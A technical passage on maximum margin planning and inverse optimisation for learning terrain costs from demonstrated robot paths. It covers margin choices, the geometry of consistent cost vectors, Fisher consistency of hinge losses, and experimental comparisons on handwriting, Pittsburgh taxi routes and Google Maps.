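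If path D is only four cells long, no weights can meet its margin. It has the same feature totals as the expert's path, so the two cost the same under any weights, but its loss is 3, so the slack is always at least 3. Since the training objective counts only the worst violation on each map, paths B and C can also miss their margins by up to 3 without increasing the slack. With a small λ, training produces the weights (0.67, 0.5). Path B then costs 1.67 and the expert's path 2.67, so the robot drives through the mud, even though the demonstration was optimal and some weights would have reproduced it.

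Slack rescaling does no better here. Path D again forces a slack of 3, and the smallest weights that keep the other penalties within that limit make mud free. With the different-action loss, the method learns no reward at all, because all three wrong paths have a loss of 1 and zero weights already achieve the lowest possible slack.

Smoothing can help if path D runs close to the expert's path. At one cell away, path D's smoothed loss is only 0.66. With path C's detour also one cell away and the mud two cells away, the learned ratio is 3.5, and the robot avoids the mud. Real maps have many routes that run beside the expert's over the same terrain, which may be part of why smoothing improved performance in 2006. Smoothing would not help if path D ran two cells away, because its loss of 1.90 would exceed those of paths B and C, and the learner would return zero weights.

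Distant paths are still worth keeping in the problem. Path C is easy to tell apart from the expert's path, but it is the one that stops the learner from giving road a negative cost. The online bound on total task loss also relies on requiring larger margins over worse paths. A practical compromise is to keep those margins within the range of costs that the learner can produce.

In one experiment in *Learning to Search*, the learner had to choose where a four-legged robot should put its foot next. The loss was half the squared distance from the expert's choice, divided by σ². Ratliff and colleagues report that an earlier version of the learner, which did not exponentiate its costs, generalised successfully only if the loss stayed between 0 and 1. The newer version could use the simple squared distance, which they attribute to the much wider range of costs that exponentiation allows.

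Another way to avoid impossible margins is to give a small loss to options with similar features. In the same paper, the learner chose grips for a three-fingered robot hand. Two grips can have very different settings and still put fingers in nearly the same places, because the fingers are interchangeable. The loss therefore paired the fingertips of the two grips in whichever way gave the smallest total distance. Grips with a low loss then tended to have similar features, so the learner did not have to separate grips with nearly the same features.

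In the extreme case, the margin equals the feature distance. Path D has the same feature totals as the expert's path, so its required margin is zero and it has no effect on the weights, which stay at (1, 3.3).

### The cone of consistent costs

The feature-distance margin also has a simple geometric meaning. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues define the consistent cost vectors as all the weights under which every demonstrated decision is optimal. For paths, they are the vectors w that satisfy

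wᵀFᵢ(μ − μᵢ) ≥ 0 for every map i and every path μ.

Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a cone, so any positive multiple of a consistent weight vector is also consistent. On the toy map, the cone is a 33.7-degree wedge between two directions. In one, the penalty for mud is 1.5 times the penalty for road, and in the other, road has no penalty.

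A margin problem selects a direction inside this cone. If v is the difference Fᵢ(μ − μᵢ), then wᵀv/‖v‖ is the distance from w to the boundary that the path μ creates. Requiring wᵀv ≥ ‖v‖ therefore keeps w at least 1 away from every boundary. The shortest vector that satisfies this points in the direction with the largest angle to the nearest boundary, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call the incenter. On the toy map, the incenter bisects the wedge, 16.8 degrees from either side, and its ratio is 3.3. The Hamming loss solution is only 8.2 degrees from the boundary where mud becomes acceptable.

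Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues interpret this distance as robustness to errors in the data. Each boundary comes from a demonstrated decision, so a small change in the demonstrations tilts the boundaries slightly. The incenter is the direction that tolerates the largest tilt before some demonstration stops being optimal.

A planner cannot use this margin directly because the distance between two feature totals is not a sum over visits, so no loss field can represent it. Maximum margin planning instead uses a loss that is a sum over visits, which lets ordinary planners do the search but gives a less central direction.

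### Two ideas of the centre

There are other candidates for the middle of the cone besides the incenter. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) looked for the consistent vector with the smallest worst-case regret under the expert's true costs, when an adversary chooses both those costs and the next decision problem. If the true cost vector has length 1 and the feature vectors of any two options are at most 1 apart, the worst regret for a learned vector is the sine of its angle to the true one, or 1 if the angle is 90 degrees or more.

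The safest choice is therefore the vector that minimizes the largest angle to any consistent vector, which Besbes and colleagues call the circumcenter. It is the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains all the consistent costs, whereas the incenter is the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the set of consistent costs. The two coincide in two dimensions, and the toy map has two features, so its circumcenter also has a ratio of 3.3, with a worst-case regret of 0.29.

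With three features, the incenter and circumcenter can differ considerably. Suppose the demonstrations show only that the cost of road is nonnegative and no higher than that of grass or sand. The circumcenter is then proportional to (0, 1, 1), in the order road, grass, sand. Because road has zero cost, the robot would take a road detour of any length to avoid even a tiny patch of grass. The incenter is proportional to (1, 2.41, 2.41), which is a much more sensible cost map. Its worst-case regret is 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the circumcenter, so it protects against the adversary almost as well.

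Besbes and colleagues found that when the learner uses the circumcenter repeatedly, its total regret can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the three-feature example, a learner that assigns road zero cost will drive over ten cells of road to avoid a hundredth of a cell of grass. The expert crosses the grass, and the learner finds out only that ten cells of road cost at least as much as a hundredth of a cell of grass. The cone hardly shrinks and the new circumcenter still assigns road almost no cost, so the adversary can pose nearly the same problem again.

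Besbes and colleagues solved this by enclosing the cone in a larger ellipsoidal cone and using that cone's axis. An adversary then can't cause regret without revealing information. Whatever the learner knows at the start, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, multiplied by the fourth power of the number of features. The 2026 bounds in the previous section are much tighter.

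For fixed training data, the incenter has two practical advantages over the circumcenter. First, it is the solution of a convex problem, whereas the circumcenter is hard to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the largest angle between one candidate and the consistent vectors is NP-hard in general. Second, the incenter problem can be extended with the usual slack variables to cases where no nonzero cost vector explains all the demonstrations. The circumcenter has no obvious meaning in those cases.

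### The augmented suboptimality loss

Adding slack to the incenter problem leads to what Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call the augmented suboptimality loss. For an expert decision x̂ with features φ(x̂), it is

max over x of [wᵀ(φ(x̂) − φ(x)) + d(x̂, x)],

where d is any measure of the distance between two decisions. If the decisions are paths, φ(μ) = Fμ and d is a loss field, this is the structured hinge loss of maximum margin planning. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out the connection themselves. They note that a Euclidean regulariser, a Hamming distance and linear features give the 2006 method, and that the general form is closely related to the structured support vector machine. With d = 0, it becomes the suboptimality loss, an established measure in inverse optimisation that has the same form as the structured perceptron's objective.

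For path planning, the formula is old. The newer work adds the geometric explanation and extends the method to decisions with continuous parts, such as how much of a product to ship. When a decision mixes continuous and integer variables, the search for the worst violation covers infinitely many options. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use duality to replace the continuous part of that search with a finite set of constraints, much as the compact quadratic program replaces a planner with the Bellman constraints.

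Their experiments used simulated experts with known costs, so the learned costs could be compared with the true ones. In the first experiment, the expert made six yes-or-no choices subject to four constraints. The researchers trained seven methods on up to 100 such decisions and tested them on 100 new ones, repeating this for ten random cost vectors. The incenter did about as well as ellipsoidal versions of the incenter and the circumcenter. All three clearly beat the other methods, including the ordinary circumcenter, both in recovering the true costs and in reproducing the expert's decisions.

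The computing times differed much more. The incenter took 98 seconds, the ellipsoidal methods took 915 and 1,345 seconds, and the ordinary circumcenter took 1,323. Choosing an arbitrary consistent vector took 69 seconds, so the incenter gave a better answer and took only 29 seconds longer. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that the three best methods succeed because they all choose vectors well inside the cone.

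The second experiment added random noise to the expert's costs before each training decision, so probably no single cost vector could explain all the decisions. There were now ten choices and eight constraints. The augmented loss and its ellipsoidal version performed best. The plain suboptimality loss, which has no margin, did worse and was only slightly faster, taking 230 seconds compared with 241 for the augmented loss. A method that directly minimised the squared distance between predicted and observed decisions also did worse and took 6,192 seconds.

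These two experiments support the use of a margin, but their design probably favours central vectors. The researchers drew the true costs uniformly from a box, so once the noise-free demonstrations have ruled out some vectors, all the remaining ones in the box are equally likely. A guess near the middle is therefore good on average. Real experts' costs may not be near the middle. For example, an operator who would accept almost any detour to keep a robot out of a river has costs close to the edge of the cone.

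A third experiment tested how much the choice of loss matters. Each decision had six continuous parts and six yes-or-no parts. One loss measured differences in both, and the other ignored the continuous parts. The first gave slightly better results overall but took 7,060 seconds, compared with 694 for the second. Changing the loss had changed the robot's route on the toy map, but it had little effect on the results here, with up to 100 varied decisions to learn from.

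None of these experiments involved planning a route, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues list tests on real transport data as future work. Their results show that a margin can help when the true costs are linear in the features, but not which loss field a robot designer should use.

### The true reward remains unknown

Every vector inside the cone explains the demonstrations perfectly, and preferring the middle is a rule for choosing among them. A better loss or a better centre therefore adds no information about the expert, and the learned ratio of 3.3 does not measure how much the expert dislikes mud.

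Another demonstration can narrow the range if it involves a different trade-off. Suppose the expert also draws a path on a new map, where the choice is between five road cells and two mud cells. If the expert takes the mud, the ratio must lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and training on both maps with the Hamming loss gives about 1.8. If the expert takes the road, the ratio must be at least 2.5, and the same training gives 3.1. This one path changes the answer as much as most of the losses in the table do, but it does so by adding evidence about the expert's preferences. Some ambiguity remains, because an expert who considers mud three times as costly as road and one who considers it ten times as costly would both take the road on both maps, so no choice of loss can distinguish them.

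## Does minimising the margin objective minimise the planning loss?

Minimising the structured hinge loss also minimises the task loss when the hinge loss can reach zero, because the task loss is never larger than the hinge loss and so is zero too. But if experts who see the same map draw different paths, no costs can bring the hinge loss to zero on all of them. The costs that minimise the expected hinge loss may then lead the planner to a path that does not minimise the expected task loss.

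A training loss without this flaw is called Fisher consistent. Suppose that experts draw path y on a given map with probability p(y), and let L(y, z) be the task loss of planning z when the expert's path is y. The best path to plan is the z with the lowest expected task loss, Σ_y p(y) L(y, z). A training loss is Fisher consistent with L if, for every p, the costs that minimise the expected training loss make the planner return such a path. The definition assumes unlimited data, no regulariser and a learner that can give each path any cost, so a loss that fails this test fails even under ideal conditions. (Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also call their augmented suboptimality loss consistent, but they mean only that when it is zero, the expert's decision is optimal under the learned costs.)

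### Three routes without a majority

Suppose a map has three separate routes of equal length. Experts choose them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the loss between any two is 1. The first route is the best one to plan because its expected task loss is 0.6, compared with 0.7 for each of the others.

If all three routes cost the same, every expert's hinge loss is 1. Now lower the cost of the first route by t, where t is at most 1. The hinge loss falls to 1 − t for experts who chose that route and rises to 1 + t for everyone else. The expected hinge loss is

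0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t,

so favouring the best route makes the objective worse. Every other change in the relative costs also raises it, and the optimum is therefore complete indifference. The planner then returns any of the three routes. Squaring the slack, as in the 2006 experiments, leads to the same result.

If the first route's probability is 0.6 instead, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.2t, which is smallest at t = 1, where the planner returns the right route. The hinge loss effectively compares one route's probability with the combined probability of all the others, so a route needs a probability above one half for the planner to return it.

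Indifference adds little to the expected task loss in this example, but it can add much more in others. Suppose 49% of experts choose one route and the rest are spread evenly over 99 others. The favourite has an expected task loss of 0.51 and every other route has about 0.99, yet minimising the hinge loss still gives all 100 routes the same cost.

### Which losses are consistent

Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, looked for the task losses that avoid this problem. They assumed that the loss is symmetric and is zero only when the two outputs are the same. With more than two outputs, they proved, the structured hinge loss can be consistent only if L is a distance and every three outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ have some output z that lies between each pair:

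L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂), and likewise for the other two pairs.

The output z may be one of the three. In the example above, z would need a loss of 0.5 to each route, and no such route exists.

Most common losses fail this condition. A loss of 1 for every wrong output fails whenever there are more than two outputs. A squared difference fails because it is not a distance. A Hamming loss fails if the loss on any single part fails, so the Hamming loss for handwriting recognition fails, because each letter has 26 possible values and every wrong letter counts 1. The Hamming loss on permutations, used for matching problems, also fails. A Hamming loss on two parts with two possible values each passes, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the hinge loss is consistent with it.

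They also prove consistency for any distance defined on a tree, where the loss between two outputs is the length of the path connecting them. The simplest tree is a line. Suppose the three routes run side by side, with a loss of 1 between neighbours and 2 between the outer two, and experts choose left, middle and right with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The middle route has the lowest expected task loss, 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the left and 1.1 for the right. If all three routes have equal costs, the expected hinge loss is 1.7. Lowering the middle route's cost by 1 reduces the expected hinge loss to its minimum, 1.4, so the planner returns the middle route. Whether the condition on triples is enough for consistency in general is still an open question.

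### What this means for paths

One path loss counts both the extra cells a path visits and the expert's cells it misses. For this loss, z lies between two paths only if it includes every cell they share and no cell that both avoid. To lie between all three pairs, z must consist of exactly the cells that at least two of the three paths visit. If the paths meet only at the start and the goal, z contains just those two cells, which do not form a path. Open ground has many such triples, so the condition fails on most realistic maps.

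Minimising the margin objective does minimise the planning loss on a simpler kind of map, where the robot passes a series of obstacles on the left or the right and the two branches rejoin after each one. If the branches are equally long, the hinge loss is a sum of separate two-way hinge losses, one per obstacle, and each of those is consistent. Consistency can fail when there are three ways past an obstacle.

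The usual Hamming loss, which counts only visits off the expert's path, has another problem. It is not symmetric when paths differ in length, and minimising the hinge loss can then go wrong with only two routes. Suppose a short route has three cells, a long one has six, they share only the start and goal, which the counts leave out, and 40% of experts choose the short one. Planning the short route costs 3 whenever the expert wanted the long one, for an expected task loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Planning the long route gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If the long route costs t more than the short one, with t between −3 and 6, the expected hinge loss is

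0.4(6 − t) + 0.6(3 + t) = 4.2 + 0.2t.

The minimum is at t = −3, so the planner takes the long route. Changing t by one unit changes every nonzero hinge loss by one unit, however large the task loss. The minimum therefore depends on how many experts prefer each route, not on the size of each mistake's task loss. If the task loss also counts missed cells, both mistakes have a loss of 9, and the majority's route then also has the lowest planning loss.

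Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that minimising the hinge loss gives the right answer if L is a distance and experts agree enough that one output has a probability of at least one half. (Yufeng Liu had proved this in 2007 for a loss of 1 on every wrong output.) A designer can test for this level of agreement by having experts draw the same map independently. The chance that two drawings match exactly is Σ p(y)², which is never larger than the highest single probability, so if they match more than half the time, one output has a probability above one half.

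Demonstrations are unlikely to agree exactly on a long path. If an expert has a 1% chance of straying into a neighbouring cell at each of 100 steps, the expert follows the intended path only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, argue that structured outputs are essentially always far from deterministic for this kind of reason. That seems too pessimistic for paths, because small independent deviations resemble a series of two-way choices, on which the hinge loss does well even when no whole path has a majority. Disagreement about which way to go, for example in demonstrations pooled from several drivers, is a bigger problem.

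### Two repaired losses

Searching for the worst violation over mixes of paths instead of single paths gives the same hinge loss, because the best mix puts all its weight on one path. Let q be such a mix, and let L(y, q) and c(q) be the average loss and average cost under it. For a symmetric loss, the hinge loss for an expert's path y is then

c(y) + max over all q of [L(y, q) − c(q)].

Nowak-Vila and colleagues repair it in 2022 by limiting the search to mixes for which y would itself be a best path to plan. The restricted max-margin loss is

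c(y) + max over q with L(y, q) ≤ L(z, q) for every z of [L(y, q) − c(q)].

The max-min-margin loss, which their 2020 paper develops from earlier work by Fathony and others, keeps all the mixes but changes the loss term:

c(y) + max over all q of [min over z of L(z, q) − c(q)].

In the three-route example, both have an expected value of 2/3 − t/15 for t up to 1. They fall from 2/3 at t = 0, where the planner is indifferent between the routes, to a minimum of 0.6 at t = 1, and then rise. At the minimum, the planner therefore returns the first route, whose expected task loss is also 0.6.

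After either repair, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the task loss. At t = 0.1 the planner already returns the first route, so the task loss is 1 for an expert who chose the second, but both repaired losses are 0.7. A training loss can therefore have either property, consistency or an upper bound on the task loss, without the other.

| Training loss | Bounds the task loss | When it is consistent | Search for each demonstration |
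|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hinge | Yes | Tree distances; any distance if one output has probability of at least 1/2 | One planner call |
| Restricted max-margin | No | Whenever the hinge loss is, or if every best output has positive probability | Best mix within a restricted set |
| Max-min-margin | No | Always | A two-player game over mixes |

The positive-probability condition often fails for paths. Suppose there are three obstacles to pass, and a third of experts go left, left, right; a third go left, right, left; and a third go right, left, left. The best plan is to go left every time, although no expert chose that path. The hinge loss is consistent on that map, so the restricted version still works there. On a map with several three-way choices, neither guarantee applies.

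An ordinary planner can't run either of the new searches. Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether fast methods exist for the restricted search in particular problems. For paths on a map without cycles, the Bellman constraints can express the requirement that y be a best plan, because it is a shortest-path condition. But the learner would then have to solve a linear program for every demonstration in every round.

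The max-min search alternates between improving the mix and improving the reply to it. For letter sequences, each step takes about as long as the Viterbi algorithm. The 2020 experiments used ten rounds per letter, with four steps in each round, so an eight-letter word took about 320 steps, whereas computing the hinge loss takes one search. In theory, the total number of steps grows as n√n for n training examples. In practice, a constant number of rounds was enough when each search started from the previous answer.

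The gains were small. The researchers averaged results over 14 random splits of each dataset:

| Task | Structured hinge, error % | Max-min-margin, error % |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from 16 measurements, 26 classes | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| Vehicle outlines, 4 classes | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Handwritten words | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Ranking, vowel data | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| Ranking, vehicle data | 14.8 | 15.0 |

The repair made no difference on handwriting, where the hinge loss is provably inconsistent, possibly because most images of a letter leave little doubt about which letter it is. None of the tasks involved paths, so the effect of inconsistency on planning is still unmeasured.

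### When the true costs are known

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study a related problem with richer data. Their learner predicts the cost of each road from features such as weather and time of day, and a planner then uses the predictions. The training data contain the actual costs c, such as measured travel times, so the natural task loss is the extra true cost of the planned route. If ĉ is the prediction and μ_c the best path under the true costs, their training loss, SPO+, is

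max over μ of [cᵀμ − 2ĉᵀμ] + 2ĉᵀμ_c − cᵀμ_c.

After rearranging terms, this is the structured hinge loss for the costs 2ĉ, with μ_c as the expert's path and cᵀ(μ − μ_c) as the task loss. The search runs the planner on the map 2ĉ − c, so the true costs c serve as the loss field.

SPO+ has the same weakness as the hinge loss. Suppose route B is one minute faster than route A on 60% of days and four minutes slower on the rest, and the features don't distinguish the two kinds of day. Always taking A wastes 0.6 minutes on average, compared with 1.6 for B. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that B is half a minute faster, so the planner takes B. *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (2020) shows that, for choices between two options, SPO+ is inconsistent when the mean and the median of the cost difference have opposite signs.

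Elmachtoub and Grigas prove consistency when the costs c have a positive density everywhere, are distributed symmetrically around their mean c̄, and have a unique best path under c̄. Symmetry means that c and 2c̄ − c have the same distribution. So when ĉ = c̄, the planner's average answer on the map 2ĉ − c matches its average answer on the true costs, and the expected subgradient is zero. Normally distributed errors satisfy these conditions, but travel times probably don't, because occasional long delays make their distribution asymmetric.

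Two newer versions protect the plan against uncertain costs, and their guarantees are also conditional. The loss in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) is consistent only for some values of a tuning parameter, and the one in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) is, with high probability, consistent under assumptions about the data.

None of these methods can replace maximum margin planning when the designer has only paths drawn on a map, because a drawn path doesn't give the cost of each cell.

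### Asking more experts, or comparing pairs

A designer can also keep the hinge loss and change the data. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, propose collecting several answers for each input and training on the output with the lowest total loss against them. They prove that the structured hinge loss becomes consistent as the number of answers grows. For paths, finding the training output takes one planner call on the sum of the experts' loss fields.

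In the three-route example, the combined answer has to be the first route more than half the time. With ties broken at random, this takes eleven experts per map, which brings the first route to 50.4%. Cheng and Duchi's general guarantee needs at least as many answers as the logarithm of the number of outputs. That is about 24 for the 35 billion paths on a 20-by-20 grid, and more if the experts are noisy. Having experts draw that many paths for each map is a lot of work, although it could be worthwhile for a few maps where they clearly disagree.

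Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, instead use a smooth training loss that compares outputs in pairs. In the three-route example, this loss compares the first route with each of the others separately, at 0.4 to 0.3, and lowering the first route's cost by t changes the expected loss by −0.2t. Mohri and Zhong prove that when the learner can give each output any score, the excess task loss is never larger than the excess training loss.

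The loss sums over all pairs of outputs, so Mohri and Zhong estimate its gradient by random sampling. This made training 23 times as fast as a structured support vector machine on a task with a very large set of tags. Most of that speedup would probably disappear in planning. Exact search is slow for tagging because any tag can follow any other, but it is faster in planning because a robot can move from a cell only to its few neighbours.

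Another option is to let the planner report that it is indifferent. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) studies a different hinge loss, for outputs made of yes-or-no parts. This loss is inconsistent for the ordinary task but consistent for a version in which the program may decline to predict some parts. A robot could similarly ask for help when very different routes are nearly tied. If the experts' behaviour is mixed, another alternative is probabilistic reward learning, which models how often experts take each path.

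### Limited features can change the verdict

Fisher consistency assumes that the learner can set the costs on each map separately. Maximum margin planning uses the same few weights on every map, which can help or hurt.

Suppose the first of the three routes is asphalt and the other two are gravel. On a second map, with one route of each kind, every expert takes the asphalt. A learner with separate costs for each map would remain indifferent on the first. If a single weight t is the extra cost of a gravel route on both maps, the average hinge loss is

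½(1 + 0.2t) + ½(1 − t) = 1 − 0.4t,

and the planner takes the asphalt on both. The clear map settles the unclear one. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes a related finding by Long and Servedio from 2013: with a restricted class of models, some losses that fail the unrestricted test performed significantly better than a loss that passes it.

Conversely, minimising a consistent loss can still produce bad weights. Cheng and Duchi consider problems with two possible answers, such as choosing between two routes on a map. The ordinary hinge loss is Fisher consistent for these problems. They prove that even when some linear rule always gives the best answer, minimising the training loss produces weights almost perpendicular to the right ones for some distributions of examples. This holds for every non-negative training loss, including consistent ones. Mohri and Zhong's guarantee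 doesn't cover this case either, because a handful of terrain weights cannot give every path an arbitrary score.

Elmachtoub and Grigas found that consistency was a poor guide to performance with limited models. Ordinary least squares and SPO+ are both consistent under their conditions, but in their shortest-path experiments the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the linear model described the true costs less accurately. When those costs were highly non-linear, a linear model trained with SPO+ outperformed random forests, a much more flexible method.

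## What have the experiments shown?

Theory doesn't establish how well maximum margin planning works on real maps. Several experiments have compared it with other methods, but most of those methods differ from it in several ways at once, so the results reveal little about any single component. Testing the loss term requires changing how the margin grows while keeping the data, features and training procedure the same. Ratliff and colleagues did this on handwriting in 2007, but the route-planning experiments of 2006, 2008 and 2023 compared whole systems.

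### One image, two behaviours

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into square cells. The robot could move from a cell to any of its eight neighbours, and A* planned the routes. For one map, the researchers took all the features from a colour satellite image. They sorted the image into five colour classes and added blurred versions of the resulting feature maps, so that each cell's features also reflected its surroundings.

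In each test, the learner received a single demonstrated path in one region and then planned a route in another. When the demonstration followed a road, the learned costs kept the new route on roads, and when it kept to the trees, the new route did too. The features and the planner were the same both times, so the difference must have come from the demonstrations. But one path per behaviour can't show how often the method succeeds.

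For a second map, a helicopter scanned the ground with a laser. The features included the mean and standard deviation of height, reflectance, hue and saturation, along with measures of local shape. In regions kept out of training, the planned path often matched the expert's. When it didn't, it still took an efficient route along roads and avoided buildings and grass. The paper shows pictures of typical results but gives no match rate. Its only quantitative plot compares the method's loss on held-out data with the loss from using costs learned from hand labels.

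### Why the loss-augmented path looks worse

The pictures also show loss-augmented paths, which are generally worse than the final ones, as a margin should make them. Suppose the learned costs are 1.67 for road and 3.5 for mud, as on the toy map. On a held-out map, the expert's path has four road cells, and another road has five and shares only the goal cell with the expert's path. The expert's path costs 6.67 and the other road costs 8.33, so the robot takes the expert's path. The other road has a Hamming loss of 4, which lowers its cost on the augmented map to 4.33, so the loss-augmented planner takes it.

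A poor loss-augmented path on a new map therefore means that the expert's path has missed its margin there, but the robot may still plan well without the augmentation. Ratliff and colleagues similarly argue that a learner that plans well on the augmented map should do even better without the augmentation.

### Two rivals from 2006

One baseline was a classifier that predicted the robot's next move from its surroundings, without planning. It trained on the same demonstrations, and its best version also used the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly, and its held-out loss was much larger than that of the two methods that learned costs. If mistakes were independent, 85% accuracy would give only about a 20% chance of making ten correct moves in a row. A wrong move can also take the robot somewhere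 the expert never went, where the classifier has no examples to copy.

The other method compared learned costs from labels. A trainer marked areas of low, medium and high cost, and a regression learned to predict these costs from the features. The trainer knew the planner well, could look at the results and try again, and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had learned from the same data. Despite these advantages, the cost maps looked right but the planned routes were significantly worse than those from maximum margin planning.

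Small errors in cost can explain this. On the toy map, the robot avoids the mud only if the cost of mud is at least 1.5 times that of road. If a trainer set the ratio at 1.4, the map would look sensible, but the robot would go through the mud. Maximum margin planning corrects such errors because it runs the planner during training.

The comparison with hand labels is the stronger of the two, because both methods gave their costs to a planner and the trainer's extra knowledge favoured the hand-label method. It still tests the whole system, though, and neither comparison included maximum margin planning without the loss. The results therefore support learning costs through a planner, but they are not evidence for any particular margin.

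### Testing the loss term on handwriting

The 2007 experiment used the handwritten words on which Taskar and colleagues had tested max-margin Markov networks in 2003. Ratliff and colleagues trained the same linear model in three ways, which differed in the lead that the correct word needed over a wrong reading:

| Method | Lead over a reading with one wrong letter | Lead over a reading with eight wrong letters |
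|---|---|---|
| Loss-scaled margin | 1 | 8 |
| Fixed margin | 1 | 1 |
| Perceptron (no margin) | 0 | 0 |

All three methods updated the weights after each word, with the same step sizes and regularisation. As in 2003, they trained on 600 words in each of ten folds. On new words, the loss-scaled margin got noticeably fewer letters and fewer whole words wrong than the other two methods. The fixed margin came second and the perceptron last.

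The loss-scaled margin had an average error of 0.20, or about one letter in five. This was statistically equivalent to the 2003 result with the same kind of features, and all ten folds took 17 seconds in total. Training on 5,500 words and testing on 600 lowered the error to 0.13, but that improvement comes from the extra data and isn't evidence for the margin. The scores of the other two methods appear only as curves in a plot, so the ranking is clear but the exact size of the gap is not.

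The shared settings may also have favoured one method. Multiplying every required lead by a constant greater than 1 affects predictions in the same way as smaller steps and stronger regularisation. A step size that suits leads of up to eight may therefore be too large for a fixed lead of 1. Tuning each method separately would have shown how much of the gap comes from the margin's shape and how much from its scale.

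The parsing results of Tsochantaridis and colleagues and the simulated decisions of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. However, none of these tests involved routes, whose losses vary much more than those of eight-letter words.

### The right route at the wrong cost

In another 2007 experiment, Ratliff and colleagues tested whether learned costs could also predict the total cost of a journey. A four-legged robot's footstep planner produced good plans but was slow, and a quick estimate of the cost of reaching the goal would help to guide its search. Each training example paired the robot's route across the ground with the cost of the corresponding footstep plan.

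One approach learned a cost map from the routes with maximum margin planning, then used linear regression to find the best scale for the whole map. The other, maximum margin structured regression, trained the cost map so that the lowest-cost routes had the observed costs. After relatively few iterations, the second approach's error was smaller than the lowest error the first reached.

This fits the ambiguity in learned rewards, since many cost maps can rank routes correctly while giving them the wrong total costs. One scale factor cannot correct every such error. A designer who needs to estimate journey costs should train on them if they are available.

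### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compared maximum margin planning with maximum entropy reward learning on real driving data. The maximum entropy method assumes that the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost, and finds the weights that make the demonstrated paths most likely. Bagnell helped develop both methods, so the maximum margin baseline was probably implemented carefully.

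The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, were too noisy or had too many loops, the researchers trained on 20% of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Given each trip's start and destination, every method predicted one route.

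| Method | Average distance matched, % | Trips with at least 90% matched, % |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest expected route | 72.4 | 43.1 |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3 | 46.6 |
| Turn-by-turn model, using its costs in a planner | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8 | 53.0 |

The turn-by-turn model assumes that a driver at a junction prefers turns that leave a lower-cost route to the destination. Maximum margin planning did better than the fastest route but worse than both probabilistic methods. On the stricter measure, maximum entropy matched about 475 more trips than maximum margin planning.

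Ziebart and colleagues argue that maximum margin planning has trouble when no choice of costs makes the demonstrated route clearly better than every alternative. This often happens when drivers make mistakes or know things that the map leaves out. Pooling data from 25 drivers could add to the problem, since two drivers may prefer different roads between the same places, and the hinge loss can then favour the wrong route.

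The experiment cannot confirm that explanation because the methods differed in their whole training objective, and the paper doesn't specify the loss field used for the max-margin result. Maximum entropy also trained on a restricted set of reasonably good paths, which made it faster and limited the influence of loops.

### Google Maps

The largest comparison is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). It uses a road network with about 200 million states, 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes. The trips span two weeks, with earlier trips used for training and later ones for evaluation. An average car trip covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

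Training on the whole world took a lot of computation, so the researchers compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. They counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

For maximum margin planning, the researchers added a margin of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to the reward of each road segment before running Dijkstra's algorithm. If every segment off the driver's route received the same margin, a completely different route of 100 segments would have to cost 10 to 30 more than the driver's. They also used a fixed bias equal to the margin plus 0.001, probably to keep every augmented cost positive, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires.

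The paper's own method, receding horizon inverse planning, combines the two older approaches. It models the driver's choices as random for a set number of steps, then assumes the driver takes the highest-reward route to the destination. The method reduces to maximum margin planning when there are no random steps and the margin is part of the reward, and to the maximum entropy method when the number of random steps is unlimited.

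The table gives the percentage of routes that each method matched exactly. "Linear" costs are weighted sums of road features, and "per-segment" costs are learned separately for each road segment.

| Method | Cars, linear | Cars, per-segment | Cars, neural network plus per-segment | Two-wheelers, linear | Two-wheelers, per-segment | Two-wheelers, neural network plus per-segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
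| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 54.1 | 55.6 |

Choosing the fastest route matched 40.3% of car trips and 45.1% of two-wheeler trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads changed these figures to 42.7% and 44.8%.

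With linear costs, maximum margin planning did slightly worse on car routes than the hand-tuned costs its training started from. Its routes also overlapped less with the drivers' routes (65.3% compared with 68.2%). On two-wheeler routes, it beat the hand-tuned costs by about two points.

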